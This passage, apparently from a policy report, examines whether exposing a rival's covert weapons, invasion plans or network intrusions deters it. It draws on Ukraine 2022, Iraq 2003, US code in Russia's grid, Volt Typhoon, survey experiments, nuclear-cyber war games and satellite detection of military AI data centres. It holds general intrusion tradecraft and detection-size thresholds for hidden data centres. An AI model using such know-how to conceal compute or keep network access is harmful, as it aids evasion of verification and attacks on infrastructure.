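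The best evidence on why an exposed state stopped its weapons programme would come from its own records. South Africa is the most promising case because it admitted its nuclear weapons programme and gave it up. But Barletta and Ellington note that on 24 March 1993, the day de Klerk disclosed the programme in a speech, officials destroyed the last documents on how the government had made its nuclear weapons policy.

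## Exposed invasion plans and displayed access to rival networks

South Africa's shafts and Russia's missile were physical objects, but a government can also expose a rival's plan of attack, which shows that it has some view of the rival's intentions. Or it can show that it has got inside the rival's computer networks, which suggests that it could do damage there. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and Britain exposed its plans on a large scale. Deliberate displays of network access are rarer and less well documented, because the access is usually worth more while it stays secret.

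### What Washington and London released before the invasion

When unmarked Russian troops seized Crimea in 2014, senior American intelligence officials stopped the Obama administration from publishing what it knew, and even from telling NATO. In *Secret Intelligence and Public Diplomacy in the Ukraine War*, Dylan and Maguire (2022) think this experience helps explain why the American and British governments were much more open when Russia massed troops near Ukraine again in 2021.

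The United States first privately disclosed what it knew of Russia's plans to invade Ukraine. In early November 2021 William Burns, the director of the CIA, went to Moscow to tell President Putin how much Washington knew about his military's movements and how seriously it took them. Two weeks later Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, briefed NATO. In early December the press reported an American assessment that Russia was planning an offensive with 175,000 troops.

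The public warnings became more frequent and more specific in the new year. In mid-January American officials said that Russia planned to send saboteurs to attack its separatist allies in eastern Ukraine and blame the Ukrainians. Britain then described a Russian plan to install a puppet government in Kyiv. In early February the State Department said Moscow was considering a fake video of Ukrainian atrocities. Zegart's *Spy vs. Spy* reports that the video was to feature actors and corpses. By 11 February officials were saying that an invasion could come within days, and Russia invaded on the 24th.

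Apart from satellite pictures, the two governments published very little raw intelligence. Most releases were short summaries, stripped of anything that might identify a source, that officials read from a lectern or posted online. The vetting was fast. A British insider told a reporter that highly classified material could be on his desk one day and public the next.

Leaders gave different reasons for releasing the intelligence. On 25 January Boris Johnson told Parliament that doing so would help achieve "credible deterrence". Four days before the invasion, President Biden said the aim was to remove any reason Russia might give to justify invading. Dylan and Maguire suspect that the main goal shifted from preventing the war to winning the argument about who had started it, although Russia's preparations may simply have become easier to see. Zegart suggests that another aim was to make Putin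 waste time wondering how the Americans knew so much and which leaks to plug.

### What the releases achieved

The warnings did not stop the invasion. Dylan and Maguire leave it to historians with access to Russian sources to determine whether they delayed it or led Moscow to drop some part of the plan. If Russia cancelled a staged attack because of the warnings, outsiders would see the same thing as if it had never planned one.

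The effect on allies is easier to trace. In December 2021 the new German government was still describing the Nord Stream 2 gas pipeline from Russia as a private business project. By mid-February, when new disclosures were coming out almost every day, Chancellor Scholz was warning Russia of serious consequences and dismissing its claims of genocide in eastern Ukraine as ridiculous. But he acted against the pipeline only after Russia recognised the breakaway provinces, so Russia's actions probably influenced him more than the American disclosures did. Zegart credits the disclosures with making it harder for countries to stay out of the conflict, but accepts that they were one influence among many.

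Russia also struggled to convince people of its own version of events. Open-source analysts quickly exposed its forged evidence. Dylan and Maguire say the analysts needed little help from governments, though the earlier warnings may have made people more alert.

Some of what reached the public may have weakened deterrence. In early February the press reported American assessments that Russia could take Kyiv within days. A leader who reads that his opponents expect him to win quickly has less reason to hesitate. Nobody outside the Kremlin knows whether these reports influenced Putin, but a government that publishes a rival's plan should consider whether it is also revealing that it expects the plan to succeed.

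Dylan and Maguire ask whether Putin could still have backed down without losing face once the world knew his plans. This is Carson's objection to publicity, but it may apply less well here because Russia had denied all along that it meant to invade. If it had sent the troops home, it could have said that it had told the truth and the Americans were hysterical. Zegart points out that many people would have believed this, and that the intelligence agencies would have looked wrong because their warning had worked. Something similar happened to Britain in 1961, when it sent troops to Kuwait to prevent an Iraqi attack that its intelligence expected, and no attack came. So the easier it is for a rival to retreat, the more the discloser's reputation may suffer when it does.

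### The effect of the false case against Iraq

In February 2003 US Secretary of State Colin Powell, with the director of the CIA sitting behind him, told the UN Security Council that Iraq was hiding chemical and biological weapons. American inspectors who searched the country after the invasion found no stockpiles.

Powell was trying to win support for a war, so the episode provides little evidence about whether disclosure deters. It does show that a false accusation can harm both the accused and the accusers. Iraq could not hand over weapons it did not have, and its truthful denials sounded just like those of a guilty government. The mistake also hurt the accusers in later crises. Nilsson writes that it damaged the credibility of American intelligence for decades.

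In early 2022 Russian officials and sceptical journalists repeatedly brought up Iraq. When the State Department's spokesman described the alleged fake video, an Associated Press reporter asked to see the declassified information. The spokesman replied that he had just delivered it, but after Iraq his description alone was a lot to take on trust.

A hypothetical example shows how much a bad record can matter. Suppose an ally thinks there is a 20 percent chance of an invasion, and that American agencies would issue a warning 90 percent of the time if an invasion were coming and 10 percent of the time if it were not. A warning should then raise its estimate to 69 percent. Now suppose that, because of the intelligence failure over Iraq, the ally thinks the agencies would issue a warning 40 percent of the time even if no invasion were coming. The same warning should then raise its estimate only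 to 36 percent, and the ally will probably wait and see.

Bayoumi's *America lied about the Iraq war. Then they weren't believed about Ukraine* links the disbelief to the Iraq war. *The Phone Call* (2026), a *Guardian* investigation based on more than 100 interviews and reprinted in the Taipei Times, calls the affair both a spectacular intelligence success and a series of intelligence failures. There were also other reasons for disbelief. NDTV, summarising the same investigation, reports that a war on this scale in twenty-first-century Europe seemed unthinkable to many of the continent's officials. President Zelensky was also sceptical and complained that the warnings were hurting Ukraine's economy.

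French intelligence services rightly doubted the American case against Iraq in 2003. In 2022 they also doubted American warnings that Russia would invade Ukraine, partly because the Americans and British could not share their sources and partly because French analysts assumed that Putin was bluffing. They were wrong, and the head of French military intelligence lost his job.

The accurate warnings of 2022 may have repaired some of the damage, but *Ukraine and Intelligence Prebuttal*, an assessment of the campaign by the British think-tank RUSI, raises the danger that frequent warnings will be seen as crying wolf. Critics had already mocked the American statements on those grounds. A government trying to convince a rival's neighbours that the rival has a secret AI programme would probably face even more doubt, because it would have no columns of tanks to point to.

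### The argument over deterrence by detection

Two years before the invasion, *Deterrence by Detection* (Mahnken, Sharp and Kim, 2020) argued that China and Russia would be less likely to commit "opportunistic acts of aggression" if they knew that somebody was always watching and could publicise what they did. It proposed keeping 92 American and allied drones over places such as the Taiwan Strait, the Baltic and the Black Sea, at a cost of about $1.4 billion a year.

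Mahnken and colleagues worried about a fait accompli, in which China or Russia seizes territory before the United States can react. The drones would give American and allied forces more time to gather and block the attack, and would record who started it. The researchers chose drones that are easy to see because the rival has to know about them. The drones don't need to catch everything, but the chance of detection has to be high enough to make the rival's leaders doubt that they will succeed.

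Trachtenberg (2023), a former Pentagon official, calls the idea a mirage in *The Fallacy of “Deterrence by Detection”*. He mainly criticises a version promoted by General David Berger, then head of the US Marine Corps. Berger had said that threats of punishment were not working against activities such as China's harassment of fishing boats, and that the United States should instead expose whatever its adversaries did. Trachtenberg replies that a state will act whenever it thinks it will gain more than it loses, and that exposure adds little to the losses of an authoritarian government that ignores the rules anyway. He points out that Putin openly expected Western sanctions and invaded Ukraine regardless.

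Trachtenberg's other examples are less clear-cut. He says that exposing the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, which broke the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, did not stop Moscow from cheating. That is true of the first years after the United States discovered the radar in 1983. But in 1989, under a new leader and after long American pressure, the Soviet government admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar. Trachtenberg also cites the public American warnings of February 2023 against Chinese arms supplies to Russia. According to press reports, Chinese companies had been shipping rifles and drone parts to Russian firms since June 2022, and Chinese suppliers sent enough gunpowder for at least 80 million rounds. Yet in March 2023 the Pentagon said it had seen no Chinese lethal weapons sent for use in Ukraine. China may have held back, hidden its help, or never planned to send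 more.

According to Trachtenberg, the retired general Frank McKenzie and a co-author argued that watching Iran can restrain it. They noted that in November 2022 the United States revealed that Iran might attack Saudi Arabia or Iraq, and no attack followed. They conceded that this did not guarantee the same result next time.

Sharp, Mahnken and Sadov (2023), in *Extending Deterrence by Detection*, answered critics who had raised Ukraine. Their reply also fits Trachtenberg's argument, though they do not name him. They say deterrence needs both detection and retaliation, because a threat to punish does not deter a rival that thinks it can escape notice. In Ukraine the allies were very good at detection, but their threats were weak. Emily Harding, one of the critics they answer, had argued in a December 2021 essay for CSIS, a Washington research institute, that deterrence by detection lacked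 both the necessary technology and a credible will to respond. The invasion strengthened her point about will but weakened her point about technology, at least for large armies.

The two camps disagree less than their titles suggest. Both accept that exposure alone will not stop a leader determined to attack, and the case of Ukraine supports this view. Trachtenberg also accepts that revealing a rival's plans is not always futile and can help unite allies.

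The invasion of Ukraine does not show whether constant surveillance prevents smaller, more opportunistic acts that a rival can easily postpone, because Russia prepared for it with an army of 175,000 and field hospitals. But the invasion still falls partly within Mahnken and colleagues' theory, because they also wanted to prevent the rapid seizure of territory in Eastern Europe, and Russia seems to have hoped to topple the Kyiv government quickly.

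The Ukraine case also does not show what happens when a warning leads to a military response. The concept depends on using the extra time to bring up enough force to block the attack. The United States had more than three months of warning, but Biden had said that he would not send troops to fight in Ukraine. The warning time helped with sanctions and diplomacy, but Putin could be fairly sure that American troops would not fight him.

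The reply by Sharp and colleagues is reasonable, but it makes their theory difficult to disprove. If they explain every failure by saying the threat was too weak, no failure can count against detection. They would need to show that detection makes a threat of a given strength more effective, which they cannot do from a single crisis.

### Why showing access can end it

Governments learned long before computer networks existed that revealing secret intelligence can end their access to it. In 1927 the British prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, justified a police raid on the Soviet trade mission in London by quoting decrypted Soviet telegrams in Parliament. The Soviet government then changed its codes. Dylan and Maguire report that this change, together with the expulsion of the trade delegation, greatly reduced Britain's ability to read high-grade Soviet diplomatic messages for the next two decades.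 In 1986 President Reagan cited intercepted Libyan messages to justify bombing Libya. Libya and Iran used the same compromised Swiss encryption machines, so his announcement may have made Iran suspicious too.

Access to a network is fragile for similar reasons. An intruder usually gets in through a software flaw, a stolen password or a supplier's equipment, then leaves behind a way to return, such as a hidden program or a working account. Defenders who learn of the intrusion can fix the flaw, change the passwords and replace the machines. They can also search other networks for the same traces, so the intruder may lose access that it never revealed. This is an extreme form of the problem that Green and Long describe with secret weapons. An intruder that reveals an implant in a rival's control room usually loses it, whereas a bomber can still fly after a rival has seen a photograph of it.

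The intruder can reduce the damage by being vague. If it says only that it is "in the grid", the target does not know where to look. A bluffer could say the same, but the target cannot safely ignore the claim, because a search that finds nothing doesn't prove that nothing is there. The intruder can also give up one foothold as proof and keep the others. That works best against old industrial equipment, which its owners cannot easily switch off to repair, and worst against a small, well-run network whose owners can rebuild it in a weekend.

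### American code in Russia's power grid

On 15 June 2019 the *New York Times* reported that the United States was stepping up its intrusions into Russia's electricity grid. Current and former officials told the newspaper that American agencies had been probing the grid's control systems since at least 2012 and were now placing potentially crippling code inside it more aggressively. This was meant partly to warn Moscow and partly to prepare for cyberattacks if a major conflict broke out. The newspaper linked the change to new powers that let the military act in foreign networks without the president approving each operation. In 2018 the US government had announced that Russian hackers had also been inside American energy networks.

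The official reaction was confused. The National Security Council declined to comment on the operations but told the newspaper that it had no national security concerns about the details in the story. The reporters took this as a possible sign that Washington wanted Russia to notice some of the intrusions. Days earlier, the national security adviser, John Bolton, had said publicly that the United States was widening its range of digital targets to warn Russia and others that their own operations would have consequences. President Trump then called the report "a virtual act of Treason" and said it was untrue. Two officials had told the paper they did not think anyone had briefed him in detail, partly for fear of his reaction.

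Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said the report, if true, pointed to the possibility of cyberwar against Russia. He added that Russian agencies were already defending the economy against constant attacks from abroad. Russia announced no change in its behaviour.

If this was a signal, it was muddled. Russia could learn from the newspaper that the Americans claimed to be in its grid, but not what would make them use the code or what Russia should do to prevent that. The president's denial made it unclear whether the threat had his support. The story gave no technical details, which protected the access fairly well. No public evidence shows whether Russian engineers found the code, or whether the report made Russia more cautious. Russia's later conduct, including its invasion of Ukraine, makes a large or lasting effect unlikely.

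### Volt Typhoon

In the Volt Typhoon case, the victim revealed the access rather than the intruder. On 24 May 2023, Microsoft and the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand announced that a group working for the Chinese state, which Microsoft named Volt Typhoon, had broken into critical infrastructure in Guam and elsewhere in the United States. The group mostly used stolen credentials and tools already on its victims' machines, which left defenders little malicious software to find. Guam has large American military bases that would matter in a war over Taiwan, and Microsoft judged with moderate confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis. China's foreign ministry called the announcement disinformation.

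American officials went further in 2024. At the end of January the Justice Department disclosed that it had removed malicious software from hundreds of home and small-office routers that the group had used to disguise its traffic. A week later American agencies said that the intruders had been inside some victims' networks for at least five years. The victims included energy, water, transport and communications organisations. The agencies concluded with high confidence that the group was positioning itself to disrupt physical services, because its choice of targets did not fit ordinary spying. One victim was a small public electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, with few secrets that a foreign government would want. The security company Dragos later reported that the intruders had stayed in its network for more than 300 days.

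The publicity was meant to help the victims as well as to embarrass China. The agencies published the group's methods so that companies could look for it. Dylan and Maguire call this a resilience gain, and it does not depend on deterring the intruder. They are more doubtful about deterrence, and cite research by Joe Devanny and colleagues which found that coordinated public accusations do not reliably restrain hostile cyber powers.

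The evidence since then is mixed. The group tried to rebuild its network of routers almost as soon as the FBI had disrupted it, and in November 2024 the company SecurityScorecard reported that the network was back. In July 2025 an official of the National Security Agency said the campaign had failed to stay quietly inside American networks for the long term. But in February 2026 Dragos, which tracks an overlapping group under the name Voltzite, reported that that group had remained active in American energy networks throughout 2025. In one case the intruders had reached engineering workstations and copied configuration and alarm data, which could help someone work out how to halt a process.

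Both accounts can be true. Defenders probably removed many of the known footholds while the group looked for new ones. Nobody can count the undiscovered intrusions. Exposure seems to have reduced China's access and made it work harder, but it has not persuaded China to stop. The group's response resembles Hezbollah's after Israel published the map of its workshops in Beirut, except that an intruder can move to another network without finding new premises.

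### When a display looks like a warning and when it looks like preparation

The code that would carry out an attack on a power grid also makes a threat to attack it believable, so the target cannot tell from the code alone whether it is a warning or the first step in a war. The *New York Times* described the American code in the Russian grid as both.

An intruder who wants to deter a rival has to let the rival know about the intrusion. China kept Volt Typhoon hidden for years, so American officials understandably read the intrusions as preparation for a conflict rather than an attempt at deterrence. Their reading may have shifted somewhat after a private meeting in Geneva in December 2024. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the following April that Chinese officials at the meeting had made indirect remarks about the attacks on American infrastructure. The American delegation took the remarks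 as a tacit admission and a warning about US support for Taiwan. China now seemed to be linking the intrusions to that support, but the Americans had to guess at the meaning, and China continued to deny involvement in public.

When a government has access to a rival's networks, the rival can act to avoid an attack only if it knows what would trigger one. Schelling's point about assurance applies here too. If the government says it will leave the grid alone unless the rival attacks first, the rival has a reason to hold back, whereas silence leaves it to plan for the worst. But a promise not to use an implant is hard to believe when the government refuses to remove it.

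Timing also affects how the target interprets an intrusion. In a calm year it can leave the discovery to its engineers and diplomats, but in a crisis it may take the same discovery as a sign that an attack is hours away. The intruder also has a reason to hurry, because once it knows that the defenders are searching, it may have to use its access before they remove it. Displaying access late in a crisis could therefore cause the attack it was meant to prevent.

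How the owner interprets an intrusion also depends on the kind of system. An intruder in a foreign ministry's email is probably there to read it, and governments have long tolerated such spying. The controls of a water plant contain little to read, so an intruder there may be preparing sabotage. A military AI laboratory falls between these cases, because its owner cannot be sure that an intruder only observed. If a government quoted a file from such a laboratory only to show that it knew about the programme, the owner might still take the message as a threat of sabotage.

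## Statistics, experiments and war games on exposure and escalation

In any single historical case, the effect of exposure is hard to separate from the effects of sanctions, military threats and domestic politics. Some researchers have therefore compared many nuclear programmes. Others have shown invented news to large samples of voters, or put dozens of teams through the same imaginary crisis. None of the studies described here involves a government revealing that it has found a rival's covert AI programme, so each bears on only part of the problem.

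### Giving the evidence to inspectors

A state that detects a secret weapons programme can give its evidence to an international body that will keep it confidential. In their work on publicity, Carnegie and Carson asked when a state would hide a violation to protect the rules. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) considers states that want to reveal a violation but fear exposing their sources and methods. An international organisation can ease that fear if it can analyse the intelligence and act on it without circulating it widely.

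*Nuclear Proliferation*, a chapter of a 2020 book, studies the International Atomic Energy Agency using new data on the intelligence that states gave it and the full set of nuclear proliferation cases. It reports that states shared more once the agency became better at protecting what it received, and that the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell.

This is the most encouraging statistical result on disclosure, and it does not depend on a few famous cases. But there is only one such agency, so it is hard to rule out the effect of other changes in the same years. The measure also counts sites that outsiders suspect, so it would fall if governments had learned to hide their sites better. Finally, the finding is about confidential sharing with an established inspectorate, and military AI has no such inspectorate.

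There is a larger statistical literature on public condemnation of human rights abuses. Carnegie and Carson note that these studies typically find that condemnation pushes the target towards compliance, though it can also provoke a backlash at home. These results may not carry over to weapons, because a government can stop jailing its critics without weakening its defences against foreign armies.

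### What voters want once they know

Carson's objection to publicity was partly that it puts the accusing government under pressure from its own voters. Researchers can test this with survey experiments, in which they change one detail of a story and compare the answers.

In September 2022, researchers showed 954 Americans a fictional news report about an attack that sank two American oil tankers in the Persian Gulf. Observers in the report said the attackers looked like Iranian naval vessels. Some respondents then read that Iran claimed responsibility, and the others read that Iran denied it. The denial lowered support for escalation by nearly 14 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Support for an airstrike was 22 percent lower, and support for war was 19 percent lower. When the researchers made Qatar the attacker, in a sample of 477, the effect was about 50 percent larger.

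In July 2023, another 492 people received much stronger evidence against Iran, including satellite pictures, testimony from sailors and intelligence from other governments. The denial had less than a quarter of its earlier effect, and the effect was not statistically significant. An earlier experiment by Pischedda and Cheon, about an explosion at a NATO base, also found no significant difference between the effects of a Russian denial and a Russian admission.

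The denials worked largely by making people less sure who was responsible. Doubt accounted for an estimated third or so of the effect in the first Iranian story and about 60 percent in the Qatari one. A government that publishes convincing proof to persuade its allies may therefore remove the doubt that was keeping its own voters calm, which would leave it less room to settle quietly.

Jardine, Porter and Shandler, in *Cyberattacks and public opinion*, asked 2,025 Americans to choose between hypothetical cyberattack scenarios. The scenarios varied in the means of retaliation, the chance of escalation and how certain intelligence sources were about who was responsible. In an example from Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024), the sources are 70 percent certain that China carried out one attack and 40 percent certain that Britain carried out the other. Respondents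 supported retaliation less when the intelligence was less certain, but this pattern depended on the suspected country.

Hedgecock and Sukin (2023), in *Responding to Uncertainty*, varied the type of attack, the damage it did, how certain the government was about the culprit, and when it identified them. Support for retaliation was high whatever the damage, and the certainty and timing of the attribution affected it most. Earlier surveys reviewed in the paper suggest that harm does matter, since people backed retaliation for cyberattacks that caused casualties but preferred restraint after election interference. If those surveys are right, exposing a weapons programme that has not yet hurt anyone should lead to less demand for retaliation than sunken tankers do.

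In a later article, Sukin and Hedgecock argue that deniable attacks make retaliation more likely but milder. The claim that retaliation becomes more likely is hard to reconcile with the finding that doubt reduces support for it, though milder retaliation is more consistent with that finding. A government that is unsure of its evidence could find this somewhat reassuring, because it will probably face less pressure to do something drastic if it openly says that it is only 60 percent sure.

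In the SolarWinds hack, which became public in 2020, Russian intelligence got into American government networks through a software supplier. The National Interest's *American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack* reports a poll in which a minority in both groups wanted a cyberattack in response: 39 percent of those who had seen at least some news about the hack and 27 percent of those who had seen less. The news may not have caused the difference, because people who follow such stories may be more hawkish anyway.

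These surveys all sampled the public of the attacked country. They cannot show whether the exposed state's citizens or leaders would refuse to back down, which is the more important half of Carson's objection.

### Teams told that a rival could disable their weapons

The experiment closest to a display of reach is the war game in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023). They ran it with 580 players in 115 teams, at places including the US Naval War College, Stanford, Norway, Argentina and Thailand. Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state. In the first scenario, an equally strong neighbour fomented an uprising in a disputed region and claimed the territory. In the second, the neighbour invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons first.

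Schneider and colleagues randomly assigned each team to one of four situations. Some teams had secret cyber access to the neighbour's nuclear command network, some learned from their own intelligence service that the neighbour had such access to theirs, some faced both situations, and some faced neither. The access would probably work, and would stop the victim from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time.

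| Team's situation | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Attacked the rival's nuclear command network, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has access, not vulnerable | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Has access and is vulnerable | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerable, no access | 28% | Just over 30% for both groups without access | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | As above | 0% |

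The vulnerable teams did not strike early, although many strategists had predicted that a state would do so if it feared losing control of its nuclear weapons. Among players whose team was vulnerable and had no access of its own, 60 percent in the first scenario and 48 percent in the second said that the vulnerability had made them more restrained with nuclear weapons. Some doubted that their weapons would work at all.

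But many vulnerable teams tried to get around the problem by letting lower-ranking commanders launch nuclear weapons or by planning to automate the decision. One team authorised its commanders to retaliate for a successful attack on the command network as well as for a nuclear attack, and planned to tell the neighbour. Learning that a rival can attack the command network may therefore make a deliberate nuclear strike less likely and an accidental one more likely.

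Teams with access were bolder and tended to trust their own cyber weapon more than they feared the neighbour's, although they had read almost the same cautious wording about whether the access would work and how long it would last. In the second scenario, 43 teams described plans to destroy or disable the neighbour's nuclear forces. Of these, 39 relied on a cyberattack, and 19 of the 39 combined it with other kinds of attack. Just over 30 percent of the teams without access still planned such an attack.

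Most teams with secret access used it, often hoping that nobody would trace the attack to them. This matters for any government that thinks of such access as something to display. The first scenario provides some evidence of deterrence. Among teams with access, 45 percent of those that were not vulnerable themselves attacked the network, but only about half that share attacked if the neighbour could do the same to them. This restraint disappeared in the second scenario.

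Each situation had only about 29 teams on average, so the difference between 28 and 41 percent on nuclear alert amounts to about four teams and could easily be chance. The result on nuclear use is more reliable, because roughly nine teams with access used nuclear weapons and no team without access did, which would rarely happen by chance.

The game differs from disclosure because the neighbour never told the vulnerable teams about its access, so they had no message to interpret, no condition to meet and no promise of safety if they held back. Schneider and colleagues also deliberately made the cyber weapon more powerful than a real one would probably be. A laboratory still developing a weapon can lose a month's work without exposing the country to attack, whereas a nuclear command network cannot safely stop for an hour. The results therefore apply more to an AI system that already helps to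 command forces than to one still in development.

The design of the network may also change the outcome. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, a 2026 follow-up by Schneider, argues that highly centralised command networks can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation, while complicated networks that serve several purposes make inadvertent escalation more likely. If so, the same display of reach could be fairly safe against one rival and dangerous against another.

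### A model of revealing weapons in a crisis

Jensen and his co-authors studied crises with a formal model, partly because the historical record is uneven, as states conceal or exaggerate their strength. In the model, an aggressor and a defender are each unsure of the other's power and resolve. Each use that Jensen recommends for a secret weapon has different conditions in the model.

Revealing a weapon can replace military action only if the state revealing it is much stronger than its rival, and the rival notices the weapon and revises its estimate of the balance of power. Between states of similar strength, a revelation makes sense when one state believes it is losing ground and is gambling to recover. The other state then needs good intelligence about that state's leaders, because domestic politics may be making them reckless.

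A state may also reveal a weapon to compensate for a war that has made it look weak. Russia's army performed badly in Ukraine, so Jensen expects Russia to show off new weapons more often than the United States does. China, by contrast, has little reason to reveal anything while American forces appear to be struggling against drones in the Middle East.

Jensen's evidence is deductive. His examples of crises over Taiwan and the South China Sea are hypothetical, and he does not count how often such revelations have worked. He warns that revealing a weapon under pressure could trigger escalation or give the enemy time to prepare a countermeasure. The pressure can come from inside the government, where officials tend to inflate threats and rival factions seize on any report that supports them.

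Jensen's model covers a state's own weapons, but the reasoning about a gambling rival could extend to exposing the rival's weapons. Suppose a government is escalating a crisis because it thinks nobody knows about its new drone swarm. If the defender reveals that it knows about the swarm and describes its preparations, the government may become less confident. The disclosure changes little if the government would have taken the same risk without the swarm.

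### RAND's games on hidden attacks

War games about AI are mostly exploratory, and organisers rarely repeat them from the same starting point. One example is the International Institute for Strategic Studies' tabletop exercise on an AI arms race. RAND's *Infinite Potential* (2026) draws on a slightly more systematic series of seven two-hour games, played between June 2025 and April 2026.

The players included former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers, who acted as the American president's senior national security advisers. The games were set around the arrival of artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. In the scenario, China exploited American anger about job losses and unsafe AI, then escalated to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players had to uncover China's part in the unrest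 and the attacks, but there was no hidden Chinese AI project for them to discover.

Protest, foreign propaganda, cyber intrusion and physical attack overlapped, and players could not work out who was responsible or how to respond in time for a decision to be useful. They also concluded that the foreign messages succeeded because people already distrusted the government and AI companies, not because the messages were convincing. A government accusing a rival of running a secret AI programme would have to persuade the same distrustful public.

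RAND looked for recurring themes in notes of the discussions. The games had no comparison group, so they can reveal problems but can't measure how much exposure changes behaviour. The delay still matters for deterrence, because if officials need months to agree on what they have found, the rival may have deployed its weapon before anyone warns it not to.

### Why leaders may act differently

Leaders might be more cautious than survey respondents, who read a few sentences, answer some questions and bear no consequences. Leaders have classified briefings and advisers who disagree, and they may have to answer for a war if they decide wrongly. But they also tend to care a great deal about their country's reputation, which might make them less willing to ignore an insult.

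Elected leaders still have some reason to follow public opinion, though leaders in Beijing or Moscow have less. The respondents were also all Americans, and Iran and Qatar are far weaker than the United States. If the attacker had been China, many respondents might have rejected an airstrike however good the evidence was.

The war-game players were closer to real decision-makers. More than half of Schneider and colleagues' players were professionals with at least 15 years' experience, and they had to reach decisions as a group, as a cabinet does. One player who pressed for a nuclear strike reported being "overruled and impeached" by the team. But only about one in six players had particular expertise in nuclear matters, and a similar share had expertise in cyber operations. The players chose from a list of 16 actions, and no opposing team responded.

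A player who finds a new cyber weapon in the briefing pack may also want to try it. The 21 percent in the table is not a reliable estimate of the chance that a real cabinet with such access would use nuclear weapons. The differences between the groups are more informative, because every team played under the same artificial conditions.

### Agreement and conflict with the historical cases

In both the war games and the historical cases, states that learned a rival had found a weak point adapted without giving up the weapon. The vulnerable teams in the games handed launch authority to local commanders, Hezbollah moved its workshops, and India probably hid its test preparations better after 1995.

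The vulnerable teams' restraint also resembles the American reaction to Volt Typhoon, which was mainly defensive as far as is publicly known. From the surveys, one would expect stronger demands for retaliation, because American agencies were highly confident about who was responsible and what the intruders were preparing for. Perhaps few voters followed the story, or perhaps an intrusion that has not yet done any damage does not anger people much.

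In the second scenario, most teams that had secret access attacked with it. There is no public sign that the United States has triggered the code it reportedly placed in Russia's power grid, but it has not been in the same situation. Neither country has invaded the other or threatened it with imminent nuclear attack, as the neighbour did in the game.

Carnegie and Carson's statistics look more encouraging than the record of the six exposed programmes, none of which seems to have ended because of exposure alone. The difference may partly reflect which programmes become well known. Quietly sharing intelligence with inspectors could discourage a government that is only beginning to explore a weapon, and few people would hear about it. A more determined government may carry on under inspection, as Iran did at Fordow.

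## What a rival can detect of a covert military AI programme

A state can only reveal what it has found, and a military AI programme may leave much less to find than the enrichment plant at Fordow. To describe such a programme with confidence, a rival has to establish whether there is a data centre, whether it is being used to train a model, whether the purpose is military, and how capable the resulting model is. These questions are listed roughly from easiest to hardest.

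Satellites can often show whether a large data centre exists, but they reveal almost nothing about how good a model is. A rival can judge that only from people, documents or the model itself. A small team adapting a commercial model may not need its own data centre, so a rival would have to start with people and documents.

### Large data centres from above

AI chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, which has to be removed from the building. Analysts therefore look for the equipment that brings power in and carries heat out. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a 2026 study published by the Federation of American Scientists, describes the signs visible in ordinary daylight images, including a very large flat roof, electrical substations, rows of backup generators, and cooling towers with big round fans.

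The analyst followed the construction of a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. On 21 April 2025 its builder, Khazna, said the steel structures were complete. A picture from 3 April shows that part of the foundations was still missing, and the steelwork seems to have neared completion only in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but the pictures gave outsiders good reason to doubt its timetable. A government could test a rival's official claims about a building site in the same way.

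Satellite pictures of a data centre are most useful during construction, when they can show where the racks of chips will stand, and so roughly how many will fit. Once the roof is on, little changes outside except the cars. Satellite pictures cannot show which chips are in the building, how many there are or what they are doing.

The study's other example is Colossus, a data centre with 200,000 AI chips that Elon Musk's company xAI runs in Memphis, Tennessee. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated from the visible cooling equipment that the site could draw between 200 and 500 megawatts. The published figure of 300 megawatts is within that range, but the analysts already knew the address, and the local utility had published the power supply of two substations. FAS warns that pictures alone may not be enough to find even a very large data centre when its location is unknown, because many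 of the buildings look too ordinary.

Infrared satellites measure heat, so they might show whether a finished data centre is running. The study leaves this to future research. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can distinguish features about 3.5 metres across, which should be enough to tell a warm data hall from a warm substation. But a chip gives off the same heat whether it is training a weapon's software or answering customers' questions.

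### How detection fades with size

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examine how small a data centre can be before outsiders can no longer detect it. (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips that most AI developers use.) They focus on enforcing a future international agreement on AI, but much of their analysis also applies to a state monitoring a rival without its consent. They measure size in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

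| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling visible from outside | Can satellites pick it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | Yes, and it would be difficult to hide |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | Mostly, if nobody is hiding it |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Much less reliably |
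| 100 | About 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | No |

These power figures are rounded. The figures for Colossus work out to 150 megawatts per 100,000 chips, so a reasonable estimate for 100,000 H100s and their cooling is about 130 megawatts, roughly what 100,000 American homes use.

Detection becomes much harder below about 10 megawatts because the cooling equipment stops being unusual. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into roughly 2,000 square metres, and a row of big cooling towers beside a building that small is suspicious. In the United States, only 3 percent of commercial buildings of up to about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones. But a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents has the same kind of chillers as a supermarket, and one with 100 fits into a 12-metre container.

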